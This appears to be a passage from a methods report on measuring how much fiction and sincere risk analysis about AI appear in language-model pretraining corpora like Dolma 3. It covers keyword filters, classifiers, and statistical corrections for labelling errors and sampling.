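The developers choose C, p and λ for each topic so that the average number of passes matches the topic's target. In the simplest version, p = 1 and λ = 0, so the curve is a straight line. For an average of 0.55 passes, C is then about 3.1. Text in the top 5% gets about 1.8 passes, and text just above the median gets about 0.4.

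If 100 million tokens of AI stories were all in the top tier, they would contribute about 176 million tokens of exposure. They would contribute 38 million if they were just above the median, and nothing if they were in the bottom 40%. Using the average for all web pages would give 55 million in every case. The sources in the formula should therefore be as narrow as the developers' own groups, which in Dolma 3 are the 480 combinations of topic and quality.

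Researchers can estimate exposure for Olmo 3 more easily by using a smaller version of the mix that the developers also released. It has about 157 billion tokens and nearly the same proportions from each source. A random sample of its tokens should already reflect most of the weighting, so researchers can label the sample and scale up the result. They still need the formula to work out what would happen under different weights.

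The weighting needs separate terms for later training stages. Olmo 3's midtraining used another 100 billion tokens. About 22 billion were web pages from the top 10% by quality, so the model could read a well-written story again after several passes over it in pretraining. About two thirds of the midtraining data was code, mathematics, questions, instructions and worked reasoning, much of it written by other models. It included 5.9 billion tokens of quiz questions that GPT-4o mini had made from Reddit threads on academic subjects. Researchers who want to measure forum writing have to decide whether these questions count as forum writing. A final stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, drew heavily on academic PDFs, which adds some weight to papers.

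### The missing books

Books need separate treatment because they can contain a lot of fiction and outsiders often can't see which ones a developer used. Roland and So recount that OpenAI trained the first GPT model only on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, so its training text was nearly all fiction. The only book collection listed for Dolma 3 is Wikibooks, a library of free textbooks, though its PDFs and web pages may also include some books. Earlier versions of Dolma included Project Gutenberg.

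Reisner's 2023 count for LLaMA, some 170,000 books of which about a third were fiction, falls between these extremes. But it covers only one collection, and we can't infer from it how many books a closed lab has now, what share of those are novels, or how many times a model trains on them.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model reads 4.5 trillion tokens of web text, 1.9% of which is creative writing, and 1% of that creative writing is about AI. The model would then read 0.86 billion tokens of AI fiction from the web. Books would add to this, assuming that a third of them are fiction, each novel has 120,000 tokens, and 1% of the fiction is again about AI. The 1% figures, the length of a novel and the larger collection are invented.

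| Book collection | AI fiction from books | AI fiction from web and books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.86 billion |
| 170,000 books, one pass | 0.07 billion | 0.92 billion |
| 5 million books, one pass | 2.0 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 5 million books, four passes | 8.0 billion | 8.9 billion |

A collection the size of the one Reisner examined would hardly change the total, but a large one used four times in training would multiply the total by ten. Four passes isn't extreme, since Chen and colleagues allow that many in their experiments and cite earlier work that found little harm from them.

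Books are the largest unknown in any estimate of fiction's share because researchers can't sample a closed laboratory's private book collection. They can sample Common Crawl, and closed laboratories probably start from many of the same web pages, though they may filter them differently. An estimate for a closed model should therefore give the fiction share without books and again with each of several possible book collections.

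Even a small collection can reverse a ranking if the other amounts are close. In this invented example, the web and the papers each get one pass, and only the number of passes over the books changes.

| Source | Fiction about AI | Sincere risk analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 60 million tokens | 70 million tokens |
| Papers | 0 | 30 million tokens |
| Books | 20 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
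| **Exposure with one pass over books** | **80 million** | **105 million** |
| **Exposure with four passes over books** | **140 million** | **120 million** |

With one pass over everything, the model reads more risk analysis than fiction. With four passes over the books, fiction contributes 60 + (4 × 20) = 140 million tokens and risk analysis 70 + 30 + (4 × 5) = 120 million. The two are equal at about 2.7 passes over the books. The texts are the same in each case, so the shift comes entirely from repeating the books, which contain only 25 million tokens about AI in these two categories.

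If the model also trained on the papers 2.37 times, as Olmo 3 did on average with its arXiv collection, the ranking would reverse again, with exposure to risk analysis rising to 161 million tokens and fiction staying at 140 million. These totals count a fourth reading of a novel as equal to the first, although a model probably learns less from each repeat.

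## Finding the text about AI in a large corpus

Labelling a random sample of the corpus would waste most of the effort on pages that aren't about AI. If 4% of pages are about AI and 1% of those are fiction, 10,000 random pages would contain about 400 pages about AI and only 4 stories. It therefore makes sense to first search for pages that are likely to be about AI.

The search makes errors of its own, and two numbers describe them. Precision is the fraction of flagged pages that really are about AI. Recall is the fraction of all pages about AI that the search flags. If a filter flags 1,000 pages, 400 of them about AI, and misses another 100, its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. With both numbers, researchers can work back to the true total:

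pages about AI = flagged pages × precision / recall = 1,000 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 500

The number of flagged pages alone is very little evidence of how much text about AI a corpus contains, because it depends on how strict the filter is. On the same corpus, a stricter filter might flag 300 pages and a looser one 5,000.

### Looking up phrases

The simplest tool counts how often an exact phrase appears. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made this fast for trillions of tokens with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text starting there. For example, the six positions in "the robot saw the robot ship" are sorted as 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4. The last two both begin with "the robot", and copies of any phrase are grouped together in the same way. To count a phrase, a program finds where its block starts and ends, then subtracts. Each step halves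 the part of the list left to search, so finding each end takes only about 42 steps, even with 4.3 trillion tokens.

infini-gram's *API Endpoint* offers such searches to the public. One of its indexes covers DCLM-baseline, the web corpus from which Tice and colleagues took their pretraining data, with 2.9 billion documents and 4.3 trillion tokens. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and used it on 46 terabytes. They estimate that one machine would need 1,200 days to index all of Common Crawl, so 1,500 machines could do it in under a day.

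These tools count occurrences, not pages, and one novel can contain "Skynet" hundreds of times. Researchers can convert one into the other by picking occurrences at random, counting how many times the phrase appears on each page they land on (m), and averaging 1/m:

pages = occurrences × average of 1/m

If one novel contains "Skynet" 400 times and 600 news items contain it once each, the tool returns 1,000 matches. If m is the number of matches on the same page as a given match, the average of 1/m over all matches is (400 × 1/400 + 600 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.601. Multiplying this by 1,000 gives the correct total of 601 pages.

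In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a search tool that counts the documents matching a term or combination of terms. They also found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, were duplicates, which inflate counts from that corpus.

Searching for combinations of terms is harder with infini-gram. By default, it finds two terms together only if they are within 100 tokens of each other. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, it estimates the result from a random subset, and the estimate for two common words can be zero. Both limits would affect a search for "AI" together with "dangerous". infini-gram mini matches characters instead of whole tokens, so a search for "AI" also counts "AIDS" and "FAIR".

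Researchers also can't add up the counts for different terms without counting some articles more than once, because a single article may contain "OpenAI", "RLHF" and "large language model". Phrase counts are therefore most useful for distinctive names and for testing which terms belong in a filter before running it.

### Rules, then classifiers

A keyword filter combines many terms into one rule and applies it once to each document, so a document that matches several terms is counted only once. It takes little compute but can't distinguish a power station's transformer from a language model's. Researchers therefore often add a classifier that scores each page, like the one that rated the quality of Olmo 3's web pages.

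*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) used a keyword filter and a classifier to remove text about dangerous biology from training data. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers, and any document with at least two of these terms went on to the classifier. The researchers had trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, including some web pages that the language model had labelled. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

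Their final figure for the midtraining data depends heavily on the settings. The keyword list alone flagged 9.36% of documents. With the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, the share fell to 4.96%, and at 0.5 it fell to 2.02%. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a lower threshold catches more of the target text but also more unrelated text. For counting AI text, the threshold should be low, because a large language model can later remove documents flagged by mistake but won't see the ones the classifier missed.

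Researchers can also run a classifier on the whole corpus instead of searching for keywords. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes using a 32-billion-parameter model to label a sample of web pages, then training a 0.5-billion-parameter model to imitate the labels. The smaller model sorted 23.6 billion pages by subject, page type and other features, which took 512 processors about a week. It found 116 million pages on mathematics, less than 0.5% of the collection, so the method can work for rare subjects. But the subject codes resemble those of a library, which would probably put a novel about a robot under literature, so anyone looking for text about AI would need to train a classifier for that purpose.

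The training examples matter more than the size of the classifier. If they all come from pages flagged by a keyword list, the classifier is never trained on stories that lack those keywords. The examples should include fiction found in other ways, such as through reading lists or the tags on fan-fiction sites.

### The filter behind the 9.30% figure

Tice and colleagues used only keyword rules, with terms they chose by hand and sorted into nine categories. A broad filter suited their experiment because they wanted to remove AI text from a corpus and see whether a model trained on the rest behaved differently.

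| Category | Terms | Examples | How a match works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Instant |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Instant |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Instant |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Instant |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | Needs a term from one of the four categories below |
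| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Needs an intelligent entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Needs an intelligent entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Needs an intelligent entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Needs an intelligent entity |

A single instant term is enough to flag a document. The other 464 terms work only in pairs, so a document containing "robot" must also contain a word such as "kills". The filter ignores capital letters and checks the whole document, and the rule as described sets no limit on how far apart the two words can be. A report on a robot football tournament would match because it contains "robot" and "goals". An article that called the artist Ai Weiwei's work dangerous would also match, because the filter treats "Ai" as "AI". Long documents are more likely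 to match because they contain more words.

The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Tice and colleagues also report how many unique tokens were left after filtering, which was 453.5 billion out of 500 billion in pretraining and 46.6 billion out of 50 billion in midtraining. The 46.5 billion tokens removed from pretraining are exactly 9.30% of the total, but the 3.4 billion removed from midtraining are only 6.8%, not 7.88%. The percentages may count documents rather than tokens, and the flagged midtraining documents may have been shorter than average. Or 46.6 billion may be a misprint for 46.06 billion, which is what removing 7.88% would leave.

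### Why 9.30% is not the share of AI text

That discrepancy is small compared with the error of treating 9.30% as the share of text about AI. Tice and colleagues prioritized recall over precision. They aimed to catch all of their examples of misaligned AI while flagging less than 10% of the training data, so the 9.30% partly reflects the limit they chose. With a 20% limit, they could have added more terms and reported a higher figure for the same corpus.

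Many of the flagged pages are probably not about AI. The most common triggers include "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers". Most language models use a design called a transformer, but the word also refers to a piece of electrical equipment and a series of toys and films. According to Tice and colleagues, the flagged documents mainly cover science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government topics. One of their examples is a podcast transcript in which the host promotes a course on networking before a guest talks about genocidal conflict between humans and an equally intelligent species.

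O'Brien and colleagues searched the same pretraining corpus with a list of biology terms, which flagged 8.42% of its documents, nearly as many as the AI filter did. That share overstates how much of the corpus is about dangerous biology, because the list includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics". When they added the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the share fell to 0.94%, about a ninth of what it had been. The AI filter may well be more precise than the biology list, but Tice and colleagues don't report its precision in their account of the filter.

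The filter also misses some text about AI. "AI" is not an instant term, so the filter will miss an article that praises AI in farming if it contains none of the technical or negative terms. It might also miss a gentle story about a robot that looks after a garden. Tice and colleagues say that the filter captures "most references to AI systems" and nearly all negative portrayals. The true share of AI text could therefore be above or below 9.30%, though the false matches make a lower figure more likely.

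### Triggers are not kinds of text

Tice and colleagues also break down the flagged documents by the reason for flagging. Most mentioned an intelligent entity and contained a negative term, and the next largest group contained general AI terminology. Any kind of text can be flagged for any of these reasons, so we can't assume that the first group is stories about evil machines or that the second is technical writing.

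| Trigger | Fiction | Sincere risk analysis | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Skynet" | *Terminator* fan fiction | An essay arguing that real AI could be dangerous without resembling Skynet | A report on the British military satellites of that name |
| "OpenAI" | A satire about the company | A warning about its models | A programming tutorial |
| "robot" and "kills" | A story about a murderous android | An article against autonomous weapons | A review of a pool-cleaning robot that kills algae |
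| "transformer" | A story about the toys | A paper on deception by language models | A guide to electrical substations |

A page can match several rules at once. An essay on a safety forum might contain "MIRI", "LLM" and "existential risk", so its place in the breakdown would depend on which match the researchers recorded. To find out how much of the flagged text is fiction, someone has to read a sample and label each document's stance.

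### What 230 test documents can establish

Tice and colleagues checked their terms against 529 documents they had labelled themselves. Of these, 230 showed misaligned AI or another intelligent non-human entity in conflict with people. The rest included pages unrelated to AI, neutral discussion of AI and a few natural examples of well-behaved AI.

Their target was to catch all 230. If a filter catches every document in a random sample of n, we can calculate how high its true miss rate might still be. With a miss rate of q, the chance of no misses is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

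(1 − q)^230 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/230) ≈ 1.3%

The rule of three, a shortcut, gives nearly the same answer, 3/230. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which covers testing such filters, cites "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", a well-known medical statistics paper on the problem.

Estimating a filter's recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, requires a random sample of all the documents it should catch. Lawyers face the same problem when they search company records for evidence. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) shows that if a search finds all 9 relevant documents in a sample, its recall is at least 70%, with 95% confidence, but only if those 9 were drawn at random from all the relevant documents.

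The 230 documents weren't a random sample. Most of them came from LessWrong, web pages that contained science-fiction terms, and a dataset of AI safety literature. A filter built from science-fiction terms will do well on pages found by searching for such terms. The list was also designed to catch all 230 documents, so they can't serve as an independent test of it. The 1.3% limit would apply only to new documents of the same kinds, drawn after the list was final.

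Suppose that 70% of the documents depicting misaligned AI resemble the test set, and that the filter catches 99% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its overall recall is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 81%, but its recall measured on the test set would be about 99%.

Precision depends on the test set too. O'Brien and colleagues tested their biology list on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, then added ordinary web pages. Precision fell from 58% to 44%, while recall stayed at 98%. Precision calculated from the 529 documents would not apply to the web either, because Tice and colleagues chose how many of those documents would be about AI.

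### Sampling both piles

The remedy is to draw random pages from both the flagged and the unflagged parts of the corpus and have annotators read them. The share of wanted documents left among the unflagged ones has a name in legal searches, elusion. If F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged pages, then

pages about AI = F × precision + U × elusion

O'Brien and colleagues report that the pretraining corpus contained 409.9 million documents. If the 9.30% figure is a share of documents, the filter flagged 38.1 million and passed 371.8 million. The sample results below are invented.

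| Part of the corpus | Pages | Pages sampled | About AI in the sample | Estimated pages about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38.1 million | 1,000 | 400 | 15.2 million |
| Unflagged | 371.8 million | 2,000 | 10 | 1.9 million |
| **Total** | **409.9 million** | **3,000** | **410** | **17.1 million** |

In this example, 4.2% of the pages are about AI, which is less than half the share that the filter flagged. The filter's recall is 15.2 / 17.1 = 89%. To estimate the share of tokens instead of pages, researchers should pick random tokens from each part of the corpus and label the passages around them.

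The weak point is the count of 10 pages in the unflagged sample of 2,000, which is compatible with an elusion from 0.24% to 0.92%, or between 0.9 million and 3.4 million missed pages. That uncertainty is tolerable for AI text as a whole but much more serious for a rare kind of text such as fiction.

Suppose that 1% of the flagged pages, or 381,000, are stories about AI. The unflagged part is nearly ten times as large, so if 0.10% of its pages (about 1 in 975) are stories about AI, the filter has missed as many as it caught. At twice that rate, it has missed two thirds of all the stories about AI. A sample of 2,000 unflagged pages might easily contain no such stories. By the rule of three, finding none would still allow a rate of up to 0.15%, or 558,000 missed stories, which is more than the filter caught.

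To show that the missed stories amount to less than a tenth of those caught, researchers would have to read about 29,000 random unflagged pages without finding one. A language model could do this reading more easily than people could, provided people then checked every page it picked out. Standard sample sizes from other fields don't suit this task. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how legal searches came to favor samples of 2,399 documents, which measure elusion (the share of unflagged documents that are relevant) to within 2 percentage points. In this corpus, 2% of the unflagged pages is 7.4 million documents.

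### Stories that avoid the word

The search probably misses many stories. A paper on AI risk almost always contains the word "AI" or "model", and usually a technical term as well, but a story may refer to its machine only as "Iris", "the ship" or "she". If a voice called Iris runs a house and one night refuses to unlock the doors, readers will understand that Iris is an AI, but the text may contain none of the 128 terms for intelligent entities. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a vast machine for everything, came out in 1909, before the words "robot" and "artificial intelligence" existed. Adding "machine" to the list would help catch Forster's story, but it would also flag washing machine manuals that warn of dangerous voltages.

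Serial publication makes fiction about AI harder to find. An author who posts a novel in 20 chapters may explain in chapter 1 that a character named Iris is an AI and use only the name after that. If each chapter is a separate web page, the filter could flag the first and miss the other 19. It would almost certainly flag the whole novel if it were on a single page.

Researchers can find these stories more efficiently by searching only creative writing, which a tool such as the format classifier of Wettig and colleagues can identify whatever its topic. Suppose that 5% of the unflagged pages, or 18.6 million, are creative writing, and that annotators find 30 AI stories in a random sample of 3,000 of them. At that rate of 1%, the filter missed about 186,000 stories, with a range of roughly 125,000 to 265,000. A random sample of all unflagged pages would need about 60,000 pages to turn up the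 same 30. The method misses stories that the classifier doesn't recognise as creative writing, so researchers still need a smaller sample of the other unflagged pages.

Recall therefore has to be estimated separately for each kind of text. In the example, the filter caught 381,000 of 567,000 stories, a recall of 67%. Suppose it also flagged 570,000 pages of risk analysis, with a recall of 98%. Fiction then makes up 40% of the flagged pages of these two kinds. Dividing each count by its recall gives totals of 567,000 stories and 582,000 pages of analysis, which raises fiction's share to 49%.

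## Labelling a sample by kind and correcting for labelling errors

A search that finds most of the text about AI leaves researchers with millions of pages to sort into fiction, sincere risk analysis and everything else. People can read at most a few thousand. A language model can label far more, but it makes mistakes, and when a kind of text is rare, even a small error rate can double its apparent share.

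Researchers usually combine model and human labelling. They have a language model label a large random sample of the text about AI, using the same rules for stance, venue and portrayal as human annotators. People then label a smaller random subset of that sample without seeing the model's labels. Researchers compare the two sets of labels to estimate how often the model is wrong and in which direction, then correct the measured shares of fiction and sincere risk analysis.

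In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) labelled 573,000 English conversations between ChatGPT and anonymous users as fiction or not, and checked the labels. They first used a word list to remove conversations that were probably not fiction. They then had OpenAI's o4-mini classify whether the user in each remaining conversation was asking for fiction, which cost almost $1,000. The three also labelled 300 random conversations by hand, with an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.90. Compared with their consensus, the model's precision was 97% and its recall 94%. It labelled 34% of the conversations as fiction, so the corrected figure is 34% × 0.97 / 0.94, or about 35%.

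An earlier search for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" gave the same 35% as the model, but the two methods overlapped on only about half of the conversations. The word search picked up requests for computer scripts and missed stories that users had requested using different words, and these errors happened to cancel out. Getting the same total from two methods is therefore weak evidence that either one labels texts correctly.

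### NarraDolma

Johnson and colleagues apply a similar approach to pretraining text in their study of narrative in the Dolma corpus. They took about 51 million three-sentence passages from 15 million documents and used an existing classifier to score each passage from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be narrative. From this pool they drew their final dataset, NarraDolma, with 13.3 million passages from 3.7 million documents. About 67% of the passages come from general web pages, 21% from news sites, 6% from Wikipedia and a related collection, 4% from Reddit and 2% from Project Gutenberg.

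The gold set, which serves as the standard of accuracy, contains 400 human-labelled passages. One author rated all of them, and two other people re-rated about 120 for most features. Annotators scored each passage from 1 to 5 on nine features of its characters and setting, and separately judged the relations between events. Agreement on the nine features, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that also works for ratings on a scale), averaged 0.75 for character features and 0.69 for setting features.

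The researchers used half of the gold set to compare three language models. None was best at everything, and they chose Google's Gemma 4 because it was cheap and accurate enough. Gemma labelled 25,000 passages, and the researchers trained a much smaller model, NarraBERT, to imitate its ratings. On the other half of the gold set, NarraBERT's agreement with the human ratings averaged 0.68. It did best on perspective (0.78) and worst on sensory detail (0.52), and its ratings were off by 0.57 points on average. For relations between events, it had an F1 of 0.75, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Keeping half of the gold set for the final test is worth copying, because a model chosen for its score on some texts will probably do a little worse on new ones.

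NarraDolma reports average scores for each source and topic, not the share of each that is narrative. History pages, for example, score high on placing events in time and low on following one person's perspective, while pages on social life and literature show the reverse. Pages on crime and law have a lot of conflict but say little about anyone's inner perspective.

Scores vary widely around these averages. The standard deviation within a single source is 96% of that for the whole dataset, compared with 92% within a topic and 89% within a format. Creative writing varies slightly more than the whole dataset, while software documentation varies less than a third as much. Knowing that a page came from Reddit, or even that it is creative writing, therefore reveals fairly little about how its story is told.

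Even if the averages were shares, they would not apply directly to Dolma, because three quarters of the sample came only from passages that the first classifier scored above 0.5. Suppose that 30% of the original pool scored that high, and that 60% of the high-scoring passages and 5% of the rest were stories. The true share of stories would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%. But high-scoring passages would make up 82.5% of the sample, and 50% of the sample would be stories. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each passage by its group's share of the pool divided by its share of the sample, here 0.36 for high-scoring passages and 4 for the others. Johnson and colleagues also balanced web pages by topic, so the real weights would be more complicated.

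Even then, the result would be the share of text that tells a story, whether true or invented. NarraDolma also leaves out Dolma's scientific papers, academic abstracts and question-and-answer sites, and papers are one of the main places where people publish sincere risk analysis.

### Classifiers for fiction and genre

Fiction is often easy to detect, even though no feature of the words defines it. Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, trained classifiers on how often a text uses 40 broad categories of words, such as parts of the body or verbs of perception. The classifiers separated fiction from nonfiction with an F1 of 0.97 on recent books, 0.89 on pages from older books, and above 0.99 when comparing fan fiction with nonfiction books. The strongest signs of fiction were words about bodies, perception, movement and physical contact. These words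 may be scarce in a story narrated by a computer with no body.

Piper and Zhou tested a related weakness with stories written by GPT-4. A classifier trained on recent books correctly labelled about two thirds of the ordinary short stories as fiction. It labelled none correctly when the prompt had asked GPT-4 for many dates, made-up social groups instead of individual characters, and no physical description. A classifier trained with folk tales as its fiction correctly labelled nearly all of both sets. An invented history of a robot uprising would share many features with the second set, so the training examples should include some fiction of that kind.

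A classifier that scores well on a test set with equal amounts of fiction and nonfiction can also be much less precise on a corpus where fiction is rare. In one such test, on five-sentence passages, Piper and Zhou's best sentence-level classifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 91%, which implies that it labelled about 11% of nonfiction passages as fiction. If only 5% of the passages in a corpus were fiction, the same error rates would give a precision of 30%.

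Genre classifiers for the web cover more kinds of text but use different categories. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a web corpus labelled by register, meaning a text's situation and purpose. The classifier's F1 was 77% on the five languages in its training data and 66% on eleven others. It labelled 18.1% of English documents as narrative and gave more than one label to another 23.6%. In *Beyond the English Web* (2021), which uses a similar scheme, narrative accounts for 22% to 36% of web samples in four languages. These narrative shares are far above any plausible share of fiction because they include news reports.

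Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, released labels for more than three billion documents. One label, "creative", covers short stories and poems but also film reviews and content about games, so it would mix a story about HAL with reviews of *2001*. It may still help to find documents for closer reading. To test their labelling models, they compared the labels with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rather than with human labels. They had trained the models on labels from other leading language models, and they acknowledge that leading models may share errors that this comparison can't detect.

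The 91.8% accuracy of Wettig and colleagues' format classifier also measures how often it agrees with a larger model, and only on the 79% of pages where the larger model was confident. Its lowest accuracy on any format was 80.5%. Anyone using it to measure fiction would need new human labels.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose that 875 of 10,000 texts about AI are fiction. A language model labels 85% of them, or about 744, as fiction. This percentage is its sensitivity, or recall. It also correctly labels 95% of the 9,125 other texts as not fiction, which is its specificity, but wrongly labels the remaining 5%, about 456, as fiction. In total it labels 1,200 texts as fiction, so fiction appears to be 12% of the sample although its true share is 8.75%.

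The correction works backwards from the 12%. If π is the true share, the observed share p is the sum of the correct and false labels:

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π + (1 − specificity)

and solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, π = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that grade other models' answers.

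If the observed share is 6%, the corrected share is 0.01 / 0.80 = 1.25%. Halving the observed share has cut the corrected share to a seventh of what it was, and more than four fifths of the fiction labels are now false. At an observed share of 5%, the formula gives zero, since false labels alone would explain the whole count. Below that it gives a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does.

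An observed share of zero is a more serious problem, because the formula can't recover cases when the labeller has found none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model flagged no defects in a batch of automated transactions in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better the labeller is than chance. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that labels fiction and nonfiction as "fiction" equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For example, a denominator of 0.2 turns a 1-point error in the observed share into a 5-point error in the corrected share.

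Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from the hand-labelled texts, and their uncertainty belongs in the result. If n is the number of machine-labelled texts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hand-labelled fiction and nonfiction texts, then the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + π² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀] / (sens + spec − 1)²

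Suppose the machine labels 10,000 texts and people label 500, of which 44 are fiction and 456 are not. The corrected share of 8.75% has a 95% margin of about 2.7 points either way. Having the machine label a million texts would reduce the margin only to 2.6 points, because nearly three quarters of the variance comes from estimating specificity with 456 texts. For a rare kind of text, much of the extra hand-labelling should therefore go to texts that don't belong to it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to choose the balance between the two groups during labelling to make the final interval as short as possible.

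If the observed share of fiction is 6%, the same hand-labelled texts give a corrected share of 1.25%, with a margin of about 2.5 points, so the data are compatible with no fiction at all.

### Several kinds at once

With more than two kinds, correcting for labelling errors requires a confusion matrix, which records how often the labeller gives each label to texts of each true kind. A single sensitivity and specificity aren't enough, because the correction depends on which wrong label a text receives. The invented example below has three kinds.

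| Machine label | True fiction | True risk analysis | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 85% | 2% | 2% |
| Risk analysis | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 18% | 88% |

The 10% in the last column might come from news reports that mention a danger only in passing. Suppose that the machine labels 10.3% of the AI text as fiction, 13.7% as risk analysis and 76.0% as neither. If F, R and N are the true shares, each row provides an equation:

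0.103 = 0.85F + 0.02R + 0.02N

0.137 = 0.05F + 0.80R + 0.10N

0.760 = 0.10F + 0.18R + 0.88N

The shares must add up to 1, so N = 1 − F − R. Putting this into the first equation gives 0.103 = 0.02 + 0.83F, so F is 10%. The second equation becomes 0.137 = 0.10 − 0.05F + 0.70R, so R is 6%, and N is 84%. Risk analysis was more common than fiction in the uncorrected labels, but it is much less common after correction. The machine labelled fiction more accurately than risk analysis, and most of the difference came from the large "neither" category.

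With more kinds, a computer solves the same equations by inverting the matrix. If the labeller can hardly tell two kinds apart, their columns will be nearly identical, and small changes in the data may change the solution a lot. Researchers should then merge the two kinds or write clearer rules and start again. They also need enough hand-labelled texts for each column, so they may have to search for extra examples of the rarest kind.

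### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. It takes the machine's share in the large sample and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the smaller one:

share = machine's share in the large sample + (human share − machine's share in the hand-labelled sample)

For example, suppose that a classifier labels 12.0% of 10,000 texts as fiction. In a random subset of 500, it labels 62 as fiction (12.4%), while people label 45 of the same 500 as fiction (9.0%). The corrected estimate is 12.0 + (9.0 − 12.4) = 8.6%. The classifier's errors don't bias this estimate, whatever form they take, provided the 500 texts are a random sample of the same corpus. A less accurate classifier does make the confidence interval wider.

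A refinement called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers, multiplies the machine's contribution by a number λ:

share = human share + λ × (machine's share in the large sample − machine's share in the hand-labelled sample)

This is the same as the first formula when λ = 1, and it does not use the machine labels when λ = 0. Researchers choose λ to minimize the variance, which gives less weight to a poor labeller's labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a closely related estimator that also adds a correction from human labels to an average based on machine labels.

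The margins below assume a true share of 8.75%, 500 random hand-labelled texts, 10,000 machine-labelled ones, and the same sensitivity and specificity as before.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Hand labels only | ±2.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (about 0.58) | ±1.8 points |

With the best λ, 500 hand labels combined with the machine's labels give about as precise an estimate as 930 hand labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse than using the 500 hand labels alone, because it uses the hand-labelled texts only to measure the machine's errors and does not use the number of them that are fiction.

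That makes prediction-powered inference the better choice for a single corpus with a random hand-labelled sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when researchers have added extra fiction to the test set, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of fiction. It also lets researchers reuse one set of hand labels for several corpora, if the error rates are the same in all of them.

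Both methods treat the human labels as correct, and undecidable texts still leave a range instead of a single share.

### How many texts to read

With perfect labels, the number of random texts needed to measure a share p to within d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

| True share | Margin | Random texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±2 points | 860 |
| 10% | ±1 point | 3,500 |
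| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,500 |
| 1% | ±0.2 points | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | ±0.05 points | 15,400 |

The size of the corpus barely affects the margin of error as long as the corpus is much larger than the sample. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. At two minutes per text, one person working full-time would take about eight weeks to read 9,500.

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of texts researchers need to read. They divide the texts into groups, sample each group separately and weight the results by group size. Suppose that a classifier with a low threshold puts 3% of the AI texts in a "possibly fiction" group. Of these, 30% really are fiction, compared with 0.1% of the rest, so fiction makes up about 1% of the whole. Sampling is most efficient when researchers sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share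 of the group that is fiction. For a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, they would read about 590 texts from the small group and 1,310 from the large one, a fifth of the total needed without stratification.

This plan is risky because researchers would expect to find only one story among the 1,310 texts, and one story is compatible with a rate as high as 0.4%, which would raise the overall share from 1% to about 1.3%. Reading 5,000 texts from the large group instead would probably turn up about five stories and limit the plausible rate to between 0.03% and 0.23%. The total would be about 5,600 texts, still well below 9,500.

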